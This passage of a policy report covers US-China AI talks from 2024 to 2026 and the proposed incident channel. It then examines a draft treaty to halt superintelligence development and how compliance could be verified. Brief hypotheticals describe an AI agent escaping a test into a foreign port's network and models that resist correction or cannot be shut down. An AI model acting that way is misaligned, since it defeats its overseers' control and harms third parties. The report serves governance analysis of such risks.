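Despite these warnings, China is making a very large national effort to put AI into use. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The current five-year plan makes AI adoption a main development strategy, and local governments offer AI companies funding and cheaper rent, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). A commentary on *Qiushi*'s website in July accepted that loss of control was a real risk but insisted that stopping the development or use of AI was never the answer. It put much of the blame on lax American regulation.

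Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very capable AI might escape control, but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. The think tank made that judgment before the break-ins of summer 2026, and the newer official texts suggest that opinion has shifted since. Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, recalls a Chinese AI expert saying at a conference that the prospect of human-level AI was not driving Party policy. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, similarly thinks that Beijing treats AI as a means to economic growth and is less interested in a race to one decisive system.

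A treaty that restricted only the largest training runs, or AI that designs its own successors, would leave nearly all of AI Plus unaffected, because a factory using AI to inspect car parts or a hospital using it to sort scans doesn't need the most advanced systems. If Beijing cares mainly about practical uses, it would lose less from such limits than American companies whose plans depend on reaching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks.

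Chinese laboratories, however, increasingly want to reach that limit too. Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. Both companies are pursuing, or at least openly discussing, the development that the regulator's own experts had urged vigilance about two months earlier, and guidance alone cannot stop them. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told The Guardian that Beijing regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and would not accept a pause shaped by American companies, The News International reports.

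Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI argues in the same article that China can reject the American plan without rejecting the fear behind it, and that the two sides have more in common than people assume. The record supports him about the fear. The Communist Party insists on controlling every other powerful institution in China, so it has its own reasons to fear an AI it can't control. But there is little evidence that China will make sacrifices to reduce that risk, since no publicly known Chinese rule has made a laboratory delay or abandon a frontier model because it might escape control.

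If the warnings are a guide to future policy, Beijing could accept a binding rule, which Chinese scientists have already proposed, that people must approve each step by which AI improves itself. It might also ask WAICO's members to adopt Chinese safety tests. TC260 names WAICO as a place to coordinate rules and standards, so officials have at least raised the idea. If the warnings mainly serve to make China look more responsible than the United States, Beijing will agree to talks, an incident channel and general promises, and ask for looser chip controls in return for anything more.

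China's conduct up to December 2026 fits the second possibility better, but Beijing has had a reason to hold back even if its fear is sincere. Chinese laboratories are behind American ones, and a Chinese limit without an American one would widen the gap and leave most of the danger in place. The absence of a burdensome Chinese rule is therefore weaker evidence of indifference than it would be if China were ahead.

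## Official US-China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

The two governments have so far agreed on talks, an incident channel and some general promises about human control. None of these agreements limits what a laboratory may train. The talks that began under President Joe Biden stopped after one round, and Trump's officials started talks again in 2026.

### Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi agreed at their November 2023 meeting in California to hold official talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one.

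The two sides issued separate accounts and no joint statement. The White House said its officials had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. According to the Chinese account, Yang's team objected sternly to American restrictions on AI, which at the time were mainly chip controls. The two governments talked about holding a second round but had not done so by the time Biden left office in January 2025.

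The statement on nuclear weapons came from the presidents' meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024. They signed nothing, but each government afterwards published an account that included a promise to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and a vaguer one to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments worded the nuclear promise almost identically, so neither could later say that the other had made it up. Two months earlier, China had sent delegates to a conference on military AI in Seoul but had not endorsed its closing document, which also called for human control over nuclear weapons. Beijing was apparently willing to make this promise to Washington but not to endorse it in a larger group.

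Both countries probably gave up little by making the Lima promise, since neither was known to want a machine to decide on a nuclear launch. The promise is also only indirectly related to loss of control. It would keep AI away from one very dangerous decision, but a laboratory could comply with it and still build a model that nobody could shut down.

### The Beijing summit, May 2026

AI returned to the official agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On the day the leaders met, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the delegations were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to keep such models out of the hands of "non-state bad actors".

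Both governments could easily share that aim, because a terrorist who uses a model to attack a power grid threatens them both, and measures against terrorists need not restrict either country's laboratories. But the protocol concerned misuse, in which the model does what a malicious person wants. Loss of control is a different problem, which better screening of customers would not address.

Bessent also said it was "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead, and that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because of that lead. This explanation was convenient for an administration that wanted to defend both its talks and its chip controls, and it does not account for Geneva, where Chinese officials were already talking about AI two years earlier.

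China's foreign ministry did not mention AI in its account of the leaders' talks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) presented the visit mainly as a set of gains for American workers, farmers and industry. However, a contributor to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from Stanford University's DigiChina, counted new institutions for dealing with mutual vulnerabilities among the summit's profound but less eye-catching achievements. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) also credited the meeting with a more pragmatic approach to AI. China's list of results from the leaders' next meeting did not include the protocol, although the phrase "best practices" reappeared in November for a different purpose.

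### New York, 20 September

During preparations for Xi's visit to Washington, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported on 9 September that Bessent had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. But on 20 September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's lead trade negotiator, in New York and proposed that the two countries warn each other of AI incidents.

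The proposed "notification mechanism" would cover incidents that could affect national security, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Bessent said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the world's two leading AI powers. On the Chinese side, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the teams had discussed AI but gave no details of the proposal.

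On 24 September, China's commerce ministry spokesman, He Yadong, called the New York talks the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism" (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The Geneva talks had been a separate exchange led by diplomats and security officials. The New York talks were the eighth round of the same process that covers tariffs and farm purchases.

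One advantage of this arrangement is that the trade negotiators meet often, have direct access to their presidents, and have a record of finishing agreements. It also makes it easier to trade concessions across subjects, so China can ask for looser chip controls when the United States asks for something on safety. That probably appeals to Beijing, but tying the AI dialogue to the trade talks leaves safety measures exposed to tariff disputes, because a breakdown in the trade talks could end the AI dialogue too.

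### The Washington summit, 24 and 25 September

In Washington, Xi and Trump approved a regular dialogue on AI and a bilateral channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' texts, which each describe the channel and a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits". The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

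They also call the technology by different names. The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese text, published a day later, uses "AI" throughout. The difference is harmless as long as everyone knows that the administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, but it could cause trouble in a legal text. A negotiator who read "SI incidents" in the usual sense, as incidents with AI far more capable than people, would conclude that the channel does not cover incidents like the break-ins of summer 2026.

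AI's place in China's list of results suggests that it was a minor item. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) puts it seventh, after cooperation against drugs and before the loan of two giant pandas to the Atlanta zoo. It also states that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", whereas its AI item does not mention any written document.

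*Before the first AI crisis* (2026), by Steve Kelly, Sylvia Mishra and Catherine Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian non-profit, described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. The White House released its summary of the summit a few hours after the paper, but the description still holds, since a decision to set up a dialogue and a channel is an agreement to keep working towards a formal agreement.

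### What the two leaders say in public

Trump's public statements that week suggested he did not want an agreement. On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, shortly before receiving Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, compares these statements with the work of Trump's officials and concludes that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy don't fully match.

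Trump could approve everything Bessent had proposed by then without contradicting himself, because a warning line between two governments is not a global rule and does not slow any American company. As long as he opposes global rules and slowing American companies, the talks can include exchanges of information, but not a shared limit on training or a test that a model must pass before release.

Trump says he refuses to slow down because China would catch up. That is an objection to the US slowing down alone, and a limit binding both countries would at least partly address it. He has not said publicly whether he would accept such a limit if American inspectors could check that China was complying. Bessent's team could explore that question without a public change of position, but nothing they have said suggests they are.

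Xi speaks much more favourably about human control of AI. Roytburg notes that Xi's White House remark on the subject closely matched what speakers had told the UN Security Council the day before, and that it let Beijing appear as the responsible party while Trump claimed that China shared his hands-off approach. Both descriptions of China's position could be true, since a government can favour human control in principle and oppose any particular rule that would secure it.

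Xi did not say what a laboratory would have to do to keep its systems under control, who would check, or what China would do about a laboratory that failed. The closest thing to a specific measure is a proposal by two Chinese ministries to add 23 AI technologies to China's export control list, partly because the technology might escape control or spread improperly, as EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports. The proposal connects a legal restriction with loss of control, but it would apply only to exports, so developers could still train a dangerous system, use it and lose control of it inside China.

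### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest official description of the dialogue at a dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises the text the Treasury released. He expected the two sides to set up the direct channel for serious incidents and to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology.

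Testing before release was the most important addition. It extended the best practices, which in May had concerned outsiders who might abuse a model, to the model itself. Testing for dangerous behaviour is one of the few ways to find a loss-of-control problem before it does harm. Exchanging practices still falls far short of setting common standards, because each country could learn about the other's methods without changing its own.

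Bessent also tried to lower expectations. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report on the speech, quotes him saying "we should harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. He added that the need to manage new risks would grow as the technology advanced, which leaves room for a wider agenda later.

*U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), a report from China's state news agency Xinhua, mentions the new dialogue and its purpose of guarding against shared risks, but leaves out the testing of models, the incident channel and the warning about illusions. These omissions don't imply a refusal, because the article covers a whole gala dinner in a few paragraphs. But the evidence for a plan to discuss testing is Bessent's statement. EconoTimes'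 *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary of the dialogue did not list testing or human authority over decisions as subjects.

### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen, on the day the new American rule on remote access to chips took effect. Xinhua reported that they agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. It also reported that Trump named "super intelligence", farm products and energy as areas for closer cooperation. The plan's contents and date are not public.

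The next day Bessent announced something more definite. He told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and he called this one of the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing the promise's scope inconsistently, first as "any military decisions", then as "major military actions", and finally as launching a "major military operation".

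A rule about any military decision would cover a drone that picks its own target or a defence system that fires at an incoming missile faster than a person could react, while a rule about launching major operations would cover neither. "Involved" is also a weak word, because an officer who approves a list of a thousand targets in a few minutes is involved even though a machine has made nearly all the choices.

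China's published account of the meeting does not confirm the agreement. In it, Xi calls for AI to stay under human control, but this is his own request rather than a promise about weapons, and there is no claim that Trump agreed. The call is compatible with a military promise, and Xi may well have made one at the meeting. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

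China's silence has several possible explanations. Bessent may have described a friendly exchange as an agreement. Beijing may consider the point already covered by Xi's general formula, or it may not want to discuss its military plans in public. The Lima promise carried no such uncertainty because both governments published it. Until Beijing publishes the Shenzhen promise, it is best treated as an American report of what Xi accepted.

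On the same day, Trump and Xi also agreed to a "Declaration toward Peace" with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the three agreed that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable. Putin said the text set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists its main subjects as UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war, but not AI. The declaration would have been a natural place to extend the Lima promise to Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals.

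### The exchange due in November

Both governments had promised another exchange on AI by the end of November, but EconoTimes reported on 17 November that they had not announced a date. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so officials may count the leaders' conversation there as the promised exchange. They may also have met privately. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session, and no results from one are public.

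The trade side of the same process moved faster. The Board of Trade, which the leaders had approved alongside the AI dialogue, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to China's commerce ministry (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). It had a specific task, a tariff reduction covering $30 billion of goods in each direction, and a farm working group was to follow. The AI dialogue has a subject but no comparable task. A missed or unannounced meeting after two months is a poor sign for the dialogue, though it hardly means the dialogue has failed.

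### How the incident channel would work

The channel is meant to let one government explain an AI accident before the other treats it as an attack. Suppose an American company's agent gets into the network of a Chinese port during a test. The port's engineers see an intrusion from American servers and report an attack. Washington could use the channel to explain quickly that a model had escaped from its test, say which systems it had reached, and help the port shut it out. Without that explanation, Beijing might retaliate for something nobody in the American government had ordered.

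Almost nothing about the channel has been decided beyond its purpose. EconoTimes reports that public statements do not specify who would staff it, what counts as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert.

Bessent's descriptions leave the scope open. In September he spoke of incidents that could affect national security, and in November of serious incidents involving a country's own models. The second version would be hard for China to carry out with open-weight models. If criminals in Brazil download Kimi K3.1 Pro and use it against an American hospital, the incident involves a Chinese model, but Moonshot cannot see what they are doing, and the hospital would know before Beijing did. A line between Washington and Beijing also would not have helped Australia in the Medicare case unless the two powers had agreed to warn third countries.

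The threshold for an alert involves a trade-off. If the two sides report every unauthorised access, staff will receive many trivial alerts, and each one will reveal to a rival something about what an American or Chinese laboratory is building. If they wait for serious damage, the alert will come too late to prevent it. A sensible threshold might depend on whether the developer can still stop the system, since an agent that can't be stopped is dangerous even before it causes damage. Neither government has publicly proposed this or any other test.

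In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article described by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche points to the Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example to follow. He argues that the United States and China still lack shared criteria for giving notice and a shared understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A message alone would not remove the danger, because a government that had sent a model to spy on its rival could also claim that the model had escaped. The receiving side would need some way to tell the difference, such as company logs or the sender's record of honest alerts.

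An alert also helps only if someone receives it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though the two militaries already had a secure telephone link. Chinese leaders have tended to see such calls as a favour to withhold when relations are bad, which is when American officials consider them most useful. Kelly and colleagues therefore want Washington and Beijing to develop a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. Regular test messages and exercises would do more to build that habit than a ceremony would.

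The two countries also differ in what companies must report to their own governments. A California law passed in 2025 gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state office, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025 give most network operators four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident, but they cover damage to networks, so a model that resisted correction inside a laboratory might not count. Neither rule was written to support alerts to a foreign government. If an American developer took the full 15 days, Washington's "prompt" alert to Beijing would arrive more than two weeks after the incident.

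The relation to the planned military memorandum is also unsettled. An escaped model could enter a military network as easily as a civilian one, and officers on both sides would then need to know which line to use. It would make sense to settle this before either document is written.

### Which agencies would have to negotiate

The officials who now lead the talks have authority over only a small part of what a treaty on loss of control would need. The Commerce Department, not Bessent's Treasury, sets export controls and tests AI models through its standards institute, NIST. The Pentagon would have to carry out any promise on weapons. The State Department normally handles treaties, but its public role in the AI talks has been smaller under Trump than it was in Geneva.

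These departments do not always agree. AsiaOne reports that Bessent voiced differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, then played them down. If China asked for chips in return for a safety commitment, Bessent could relay the request to Washington but could not grant it without Lutnick's agreement or a decision by Trump.

Responsibility in China is at least as scattered. He Lifeng leads the trade talks, and the commerce ministry makes public statements about them. The foreign ministry published the Washington results. The internet regulator oversees chatbot registration and the standards committee that wrote the safety framework, while the commerce and science ministries drafted the new export controls. The security ministry has its own concerns about American models. The armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, and not to the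 government in which He Lifeng is a vice premier, so he cannot commit them to anything.

This division of labour favours several smaller measures over one treaty. Cyber agencies could run the incident channel under a simple exchange of letters. Testing institutes could compare methods, although China's institute has so far done little testing of its own. Defence officials could put the promise about military decisions in writing. Each measure could start when the officials responsible were ready, and a dispute over chips need not delay the rest. A single treaty would need all these agencies to agree at the same time, and US ratification would also require a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

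A serious objection to building in layers is that governments tend to complete the easiest layers first and may stop there, with only a channel and a few seminars. The layer that matters most for loss of control is a limit on training the most dangerous systems, and neither country has publicly given any agency the job of setting one. No one in the current talks would naturally bring it up. Smaller measures can prepare for such a limit by building trust and a common vocabulary, but only the two presidents could put it on the agenda.

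### What analysts expect

Most analysts expect small steps. Analysts told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that substantial cooperation was unlikely soon, because both countries see AI as central to their economic and military rivalry. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, said both wanted to avoid a catastrophe but that their commitment to competing made it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by EconoTimes, suggested starting by sharing non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could slow even this.

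George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, is a little more hopeful. He told the Associated Press in September that the notification mechanism set a precedent other countries might follow. In Shenzhen two months later, he told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that the two sides might build trust by starting with something easy. That implies AI would come later.

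The forecasts of slow progress have held up so far, but they assume that the danger will look much as it does now. The break-ins of summer 2026 were probably one reason Bessent proposed an alert line when he did, but they led to nothing stronger. A worse incident might lead to something stronger, particularly if it harmed both countries, but it could also convince each country that the other was to blame.

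### Where the results stand on the ladder

| Step | What the two countries have agreed | Who has confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Talks in Geneva (May 2024); a new AI dialogue (September 2026) | Both |
| Incident channel | To set one up (September 2026) | Both |
| Political commitment | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (November 2024) | Both |
| Political commitment | Human involvement in major military decisions (November 2026) | The United States only |
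| Binding treaty with verification | Nothing | |

The US and China made two political commitments before setting up a channel, but both concern weapons. On loss of control, the talks have so far produced a dialogue and a plan for a channel. A comparable commitment might be a joint statement that no AI should improve or copy itself without human approval, which Chinese and Western scientists have already proposed. It would need no inspectors or Senate vote, and Trump could describe it as common sense rather than regulation.

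Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will have more urgent business than AI. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and AsiaOne expects them to decide on the truce and the $30 billion tariff cuts at that meeting. The most useful results on AI would be modest: a named office at each end of the incident channel, a written threshold for alerts, and Chinese confirmation of what Bessent says Xi accepted in Shenzhen.

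## A draft treaty led by the United States and China, and how it would be checked

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has published a draft treaty on loss of control. The fullest draft centred on the two countries is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It was published that November by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, that considers superintelligence a likely cause of human extinction. Its fifteen articles, which come with commentary, are meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people can do it safely, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist, and they offer the text as an example for negotiators to change.

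### Two powers in charge

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it would act only by consensus, so either could block any decision. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would oversee inspections and keep the technical rules up to date. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries approved it.

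Other states could join, suggest amendments and attend some Council meetings by invitation. They could vote only if the two powers admitted them to the Council, and amendments would take effect as soon as the Council adopted them. Brazil and Indonesia joined WAICO on a promise of equal participation, but under this treaty Washington and Beijing could change the rules without their consent. Their main reason to join would be access to AI chips, which members could buy under monitoring and outsiders normally could not buy at all.

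The consensus rule also weakens inspection. A member that suspects cheating could request a challenge inspection, a visit to the suspected site at a day's notice. But the Council would have to agree first, so China and the United States could each veto visits to their own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft is modeled, gives a country no right to refuse such a visit. Negotiators could fix this by denying the inspected power a vote on its own case. As drafted, the treaty would leave each power heavily dependent on its own satellites and spies, though it forbids members from obstructing such monitoring or hiding from it.

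### What the draft would forbid

The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into a model.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report with all code and data; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site; approved techniques only |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
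| Further training, above 10^23 FLOP, of a model older than the agreement | Banned |

The ceiling is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using those models but could not train new ones on that scale. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they chose a compute limit low enough to leave a margin for error.

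A limit on training is hard to enforce if people can hide large clusters of chips. The draft therefore requires any linked group of chips with more computing speed or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s to be kept in a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. Companies would still own their chips and could use them remotely.

Under this rule, China's best free models would give its partners less of the independence from outsiders that makes those models attractive. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about 1.5 terabytes of memory at four bits per parameter, and sixteen H100s have only 1.28 terabytes. A ministry in Zambia could therefore run the model in a declared data centre, but not on its own unmonitored machines unless someone compressed it further.

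The research rules cover new methods that make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, methods for spreading a training run across many small sites, and better AI chips or ways of making them. Research on specific uses, such as diagnosing disease, would stay legal.

The chip rules would be hard for Beijing to accept. A ban on improving chips would freeze Huawei's four-year lag behind Nvidia. The technical body would normally approve sales of finished chips between members, though nobody would have to sell. Sales of chip-making machines would need the consent of both powers, which would give Washington a veto. China would get somewhat easier access to finished chips but lose the right to develop a substitute for the machines, which it needs more than the chips. A shared limit on training would make inferior hardware less of a military danger, but Chinese negotiators would be unlikely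 to accept the chip rules unchanged.

### Enforcement, withdrawal and the stages before it

A member accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The Council could then order extra monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft allows "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Any member could take such action if there was credible evidence that any state, member or not, was trying to build superintelligence. Other members would promise not to treat a measured action as a provocation.

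Scher and colleagues argue that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent. That is plausible for a small country with one hidden data centre. But a strike on American or Chinese soil would be an attack on a nuclear power, and no government could count on a treaty to stop the other side from retaliating. The Council also could not punish either power without that power's vote. If either the United States or China cheated, the realistic penalty is that the other would start training again.

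A member could leave after twelve months' notice, but first it would have to give up or disable its large clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. This clause would mainly bind weaker members, because the United States holds most of the world's AI compute and it is hard to see who could make it comply.

The drafters also describe a six-stage path, which they present as a scenario, not a recommendation. In the first stage, the two leaders issue a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, banks or hospitals. The second adds secure lines between officials, yearly confidential reports on the most consequential systems and advance notice of large training runs. In the third, the two powers negotiate limits and test ways of checking them. The full agreement is the fourth stage. The fifth is a long period of safety research,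 and the sixth, if that research succeeds, is superintelligence.

Washington and Beijing have taken some of the steps in the first two stages. They have made promises about weapons and decided to set up an incident channel, but they have not agreed to report on their systems or give advance notice of training runs. Advance notice would be a useful next step because it would impose no limits and would show whether each government knows what its own laboratories are doing.

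### How long a forbidden run would take

The length of a training run is the total number of operations divided by the number the cluster performs each second. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, and a well-run training job uses perhaps half that capacity. A cluster of 1,000 H100s, which would have cost about $31 million in 2025, therefore performs about 10^18 useful operations a second. It would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a million seconds, or just under twelve days.

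Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the same total, so the drafters set the limit at 16. That many chips could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but the drafters consider models trained with that much compute harmless for now.

Members would have to update their lists of chips every 90 days, and an undeclared cluster of 1,000 chips could finish seven forbidden training runs of 10^24 FLOP in that time. Occasional visits would be too slow, so inspectors would need to watch the declared sites continuously and find the undeclared ones early. A single run of that size would not be a disaster with today's methods, since many stronger models already exist. The same 1,000 chips would need more than three years to reach 10^26 FLOP, which gives other countries much longer to find them.

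### Finding and counting the chips

Each government would locate existing chips by ordering owners to declare their clusters and comparing these declarations with manufacturers' sales records. Satellites can identify the largest sites by their power lines, substations and waste heat. Inspectors would also visit aluminium smelters, which use comparable amounts of power, to make sure nobody had turned one into a data centre.

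Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a cluster of 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be hard to find. Under their timetable, clusters above 10,000 would be monitored from the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The rest could take up to two years. The treaty text gives members only 120 days to declare and consolidate every cluster above 16 H100s, which seems unrealistic given that timetable.

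Smuggled chips would be a particular problem because sales records do not show who has them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers have brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China. If 1 per cent of that computing power stayed hidden in one place, it could complete a forbidden run in under two days. China would also have to declare hardware that reached it in breach of American rules, so the two sides would probably need to agree on an amnesty first.

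New chips are easier to track. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than twenty factories that make the most advanced AI chips. Only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, and two or three companies dominate memory production. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared site, but they would need access to Chinese factories as well as TSMC's in Taiwan. Taiwan's disputed status complicates this, though it already accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

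At each data centre, inspectors would count the chips, check serial numbers, install cameras and control what leaves the building. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. Cameras and seals could cover part of the time between visits.

### Telling training from ordinary use

Training a model and running a finished one involve the same basic arithmetic, so inspectors cannot tell what a chip is doing just from knowing that it is busy. But the two differ in how chips communicate. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on different batches of data and constantly exchange corrections to the model's parameters, while a chatbot answering questions mostly sends out text. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside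 each group and very slow ones between groups. Each group could still run a chatbot, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together.

This method needs no access to secret code, but it would make some legitimate uses harder, such as generating video. It would also stop working if researchers learned to train well over slow connections, so the draft bans research into doing so.

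In another approach, the operator logs everything its chips do, and inspectors repeat small samples of the work on a computer that both countries trust. If the results match the logs, and the confirmed work accounts for nearly all the available chip time, too little time is left for a secret training run. The difficulty is building a computer that both countries trust not to leak what it processes.

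Scher and Thiergart estimated how much development each method needed as of November 2024:

| Method | What it would show | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registries and on-site counts | Where declared chips are | Under a year |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | That the groups are not training one large model | Under a year |
| Joint control of what enters and leaves a site | That nobody is removing chips | Under two years |
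| Comparing power use with a known pattern | That chips are still doing approved work | Under two years |
| Location signals from the chips | Roughly where each chip is | Two to four years |
| Repeating samples of logged work | That the operator's records are true | One to five years |
| Tamper-proof processors beside the chips | What each chip is doing | Two to five years |

Two years later, some of the harder methods should be nearly ready, but progress has been slow. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant advance in controls built into chips and still expected these to take two to five years. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record a data centre's traffic with the outside world for later checking, but gives only a schematic design.

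Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, an inspector who is allowed to read the code does not need a sophisticated sensor. A treaty signed soon would therefore need more intrusive inspections than one signed in five years, although slow connections between chips are an exception.

The two countries could test some verification methods before any treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests practising on export controls, for example with live video tours in which an auditor tells the data centre's staff where to point the camera. The United States already licenses some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China and could make such tours a condition of sale. China might resist, but the stakes would be much lower than in a treaty about its most advanced models.

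### Limits that age and secrets that leak

Algorithms improve, so a fixed training limit allows more capable models every year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. A model that needs 10^26 FLOP to train today would need only 10^24 in a little over four years at the low estimate, or in about thirteen months at the high one. The limit of 16 chips would weaken at the same rate. Even at the low estimate, it would have to fall to about two chips within two years to give the same protection.

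The draft lets the technical body lower the limits and bans the research that makes them outdated. If the body only lowered the limits, home computers would eventually be subject to inspection, which Scher and colleagues consider both unacceptable and impractical. A halt that lasts more than a few years therefore depends on the research ban, which is the hardest part of the draft to check.

Scher (2026) reports in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from experiments using less than eight H100s' worth of computing power, which is half the amount the draft would leave unmonitored. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would still need big clusters to find out which ones work at scale. The number of people who can do frontier research is also small,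 probably tens of thousands at most.

Scher lists 28 possible ways to check a research ban or make it easier to keep, including interviews, rewards for whistleblowers, resident auditors and AI tools that search a company's code for forbidden work. He estimates that criminal penalties would cut frontier research to 1 to 10 per cent of its present level, but calls the figure speculative. Penalties would do less to stop a secret government project, because its staff would be obeying orders. The draft offers asylum to whistleblowers, but a Chinese scientist at a closed military site would first have to get out of the country.

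As AI takes over more of the research, the number of human experts will matter less. Companies could copy an AI system that does research onto many machines, and nobody could interview it about its career as they could a human researcher. But governments could monitor AI systems much more closely than would be ethical with people.

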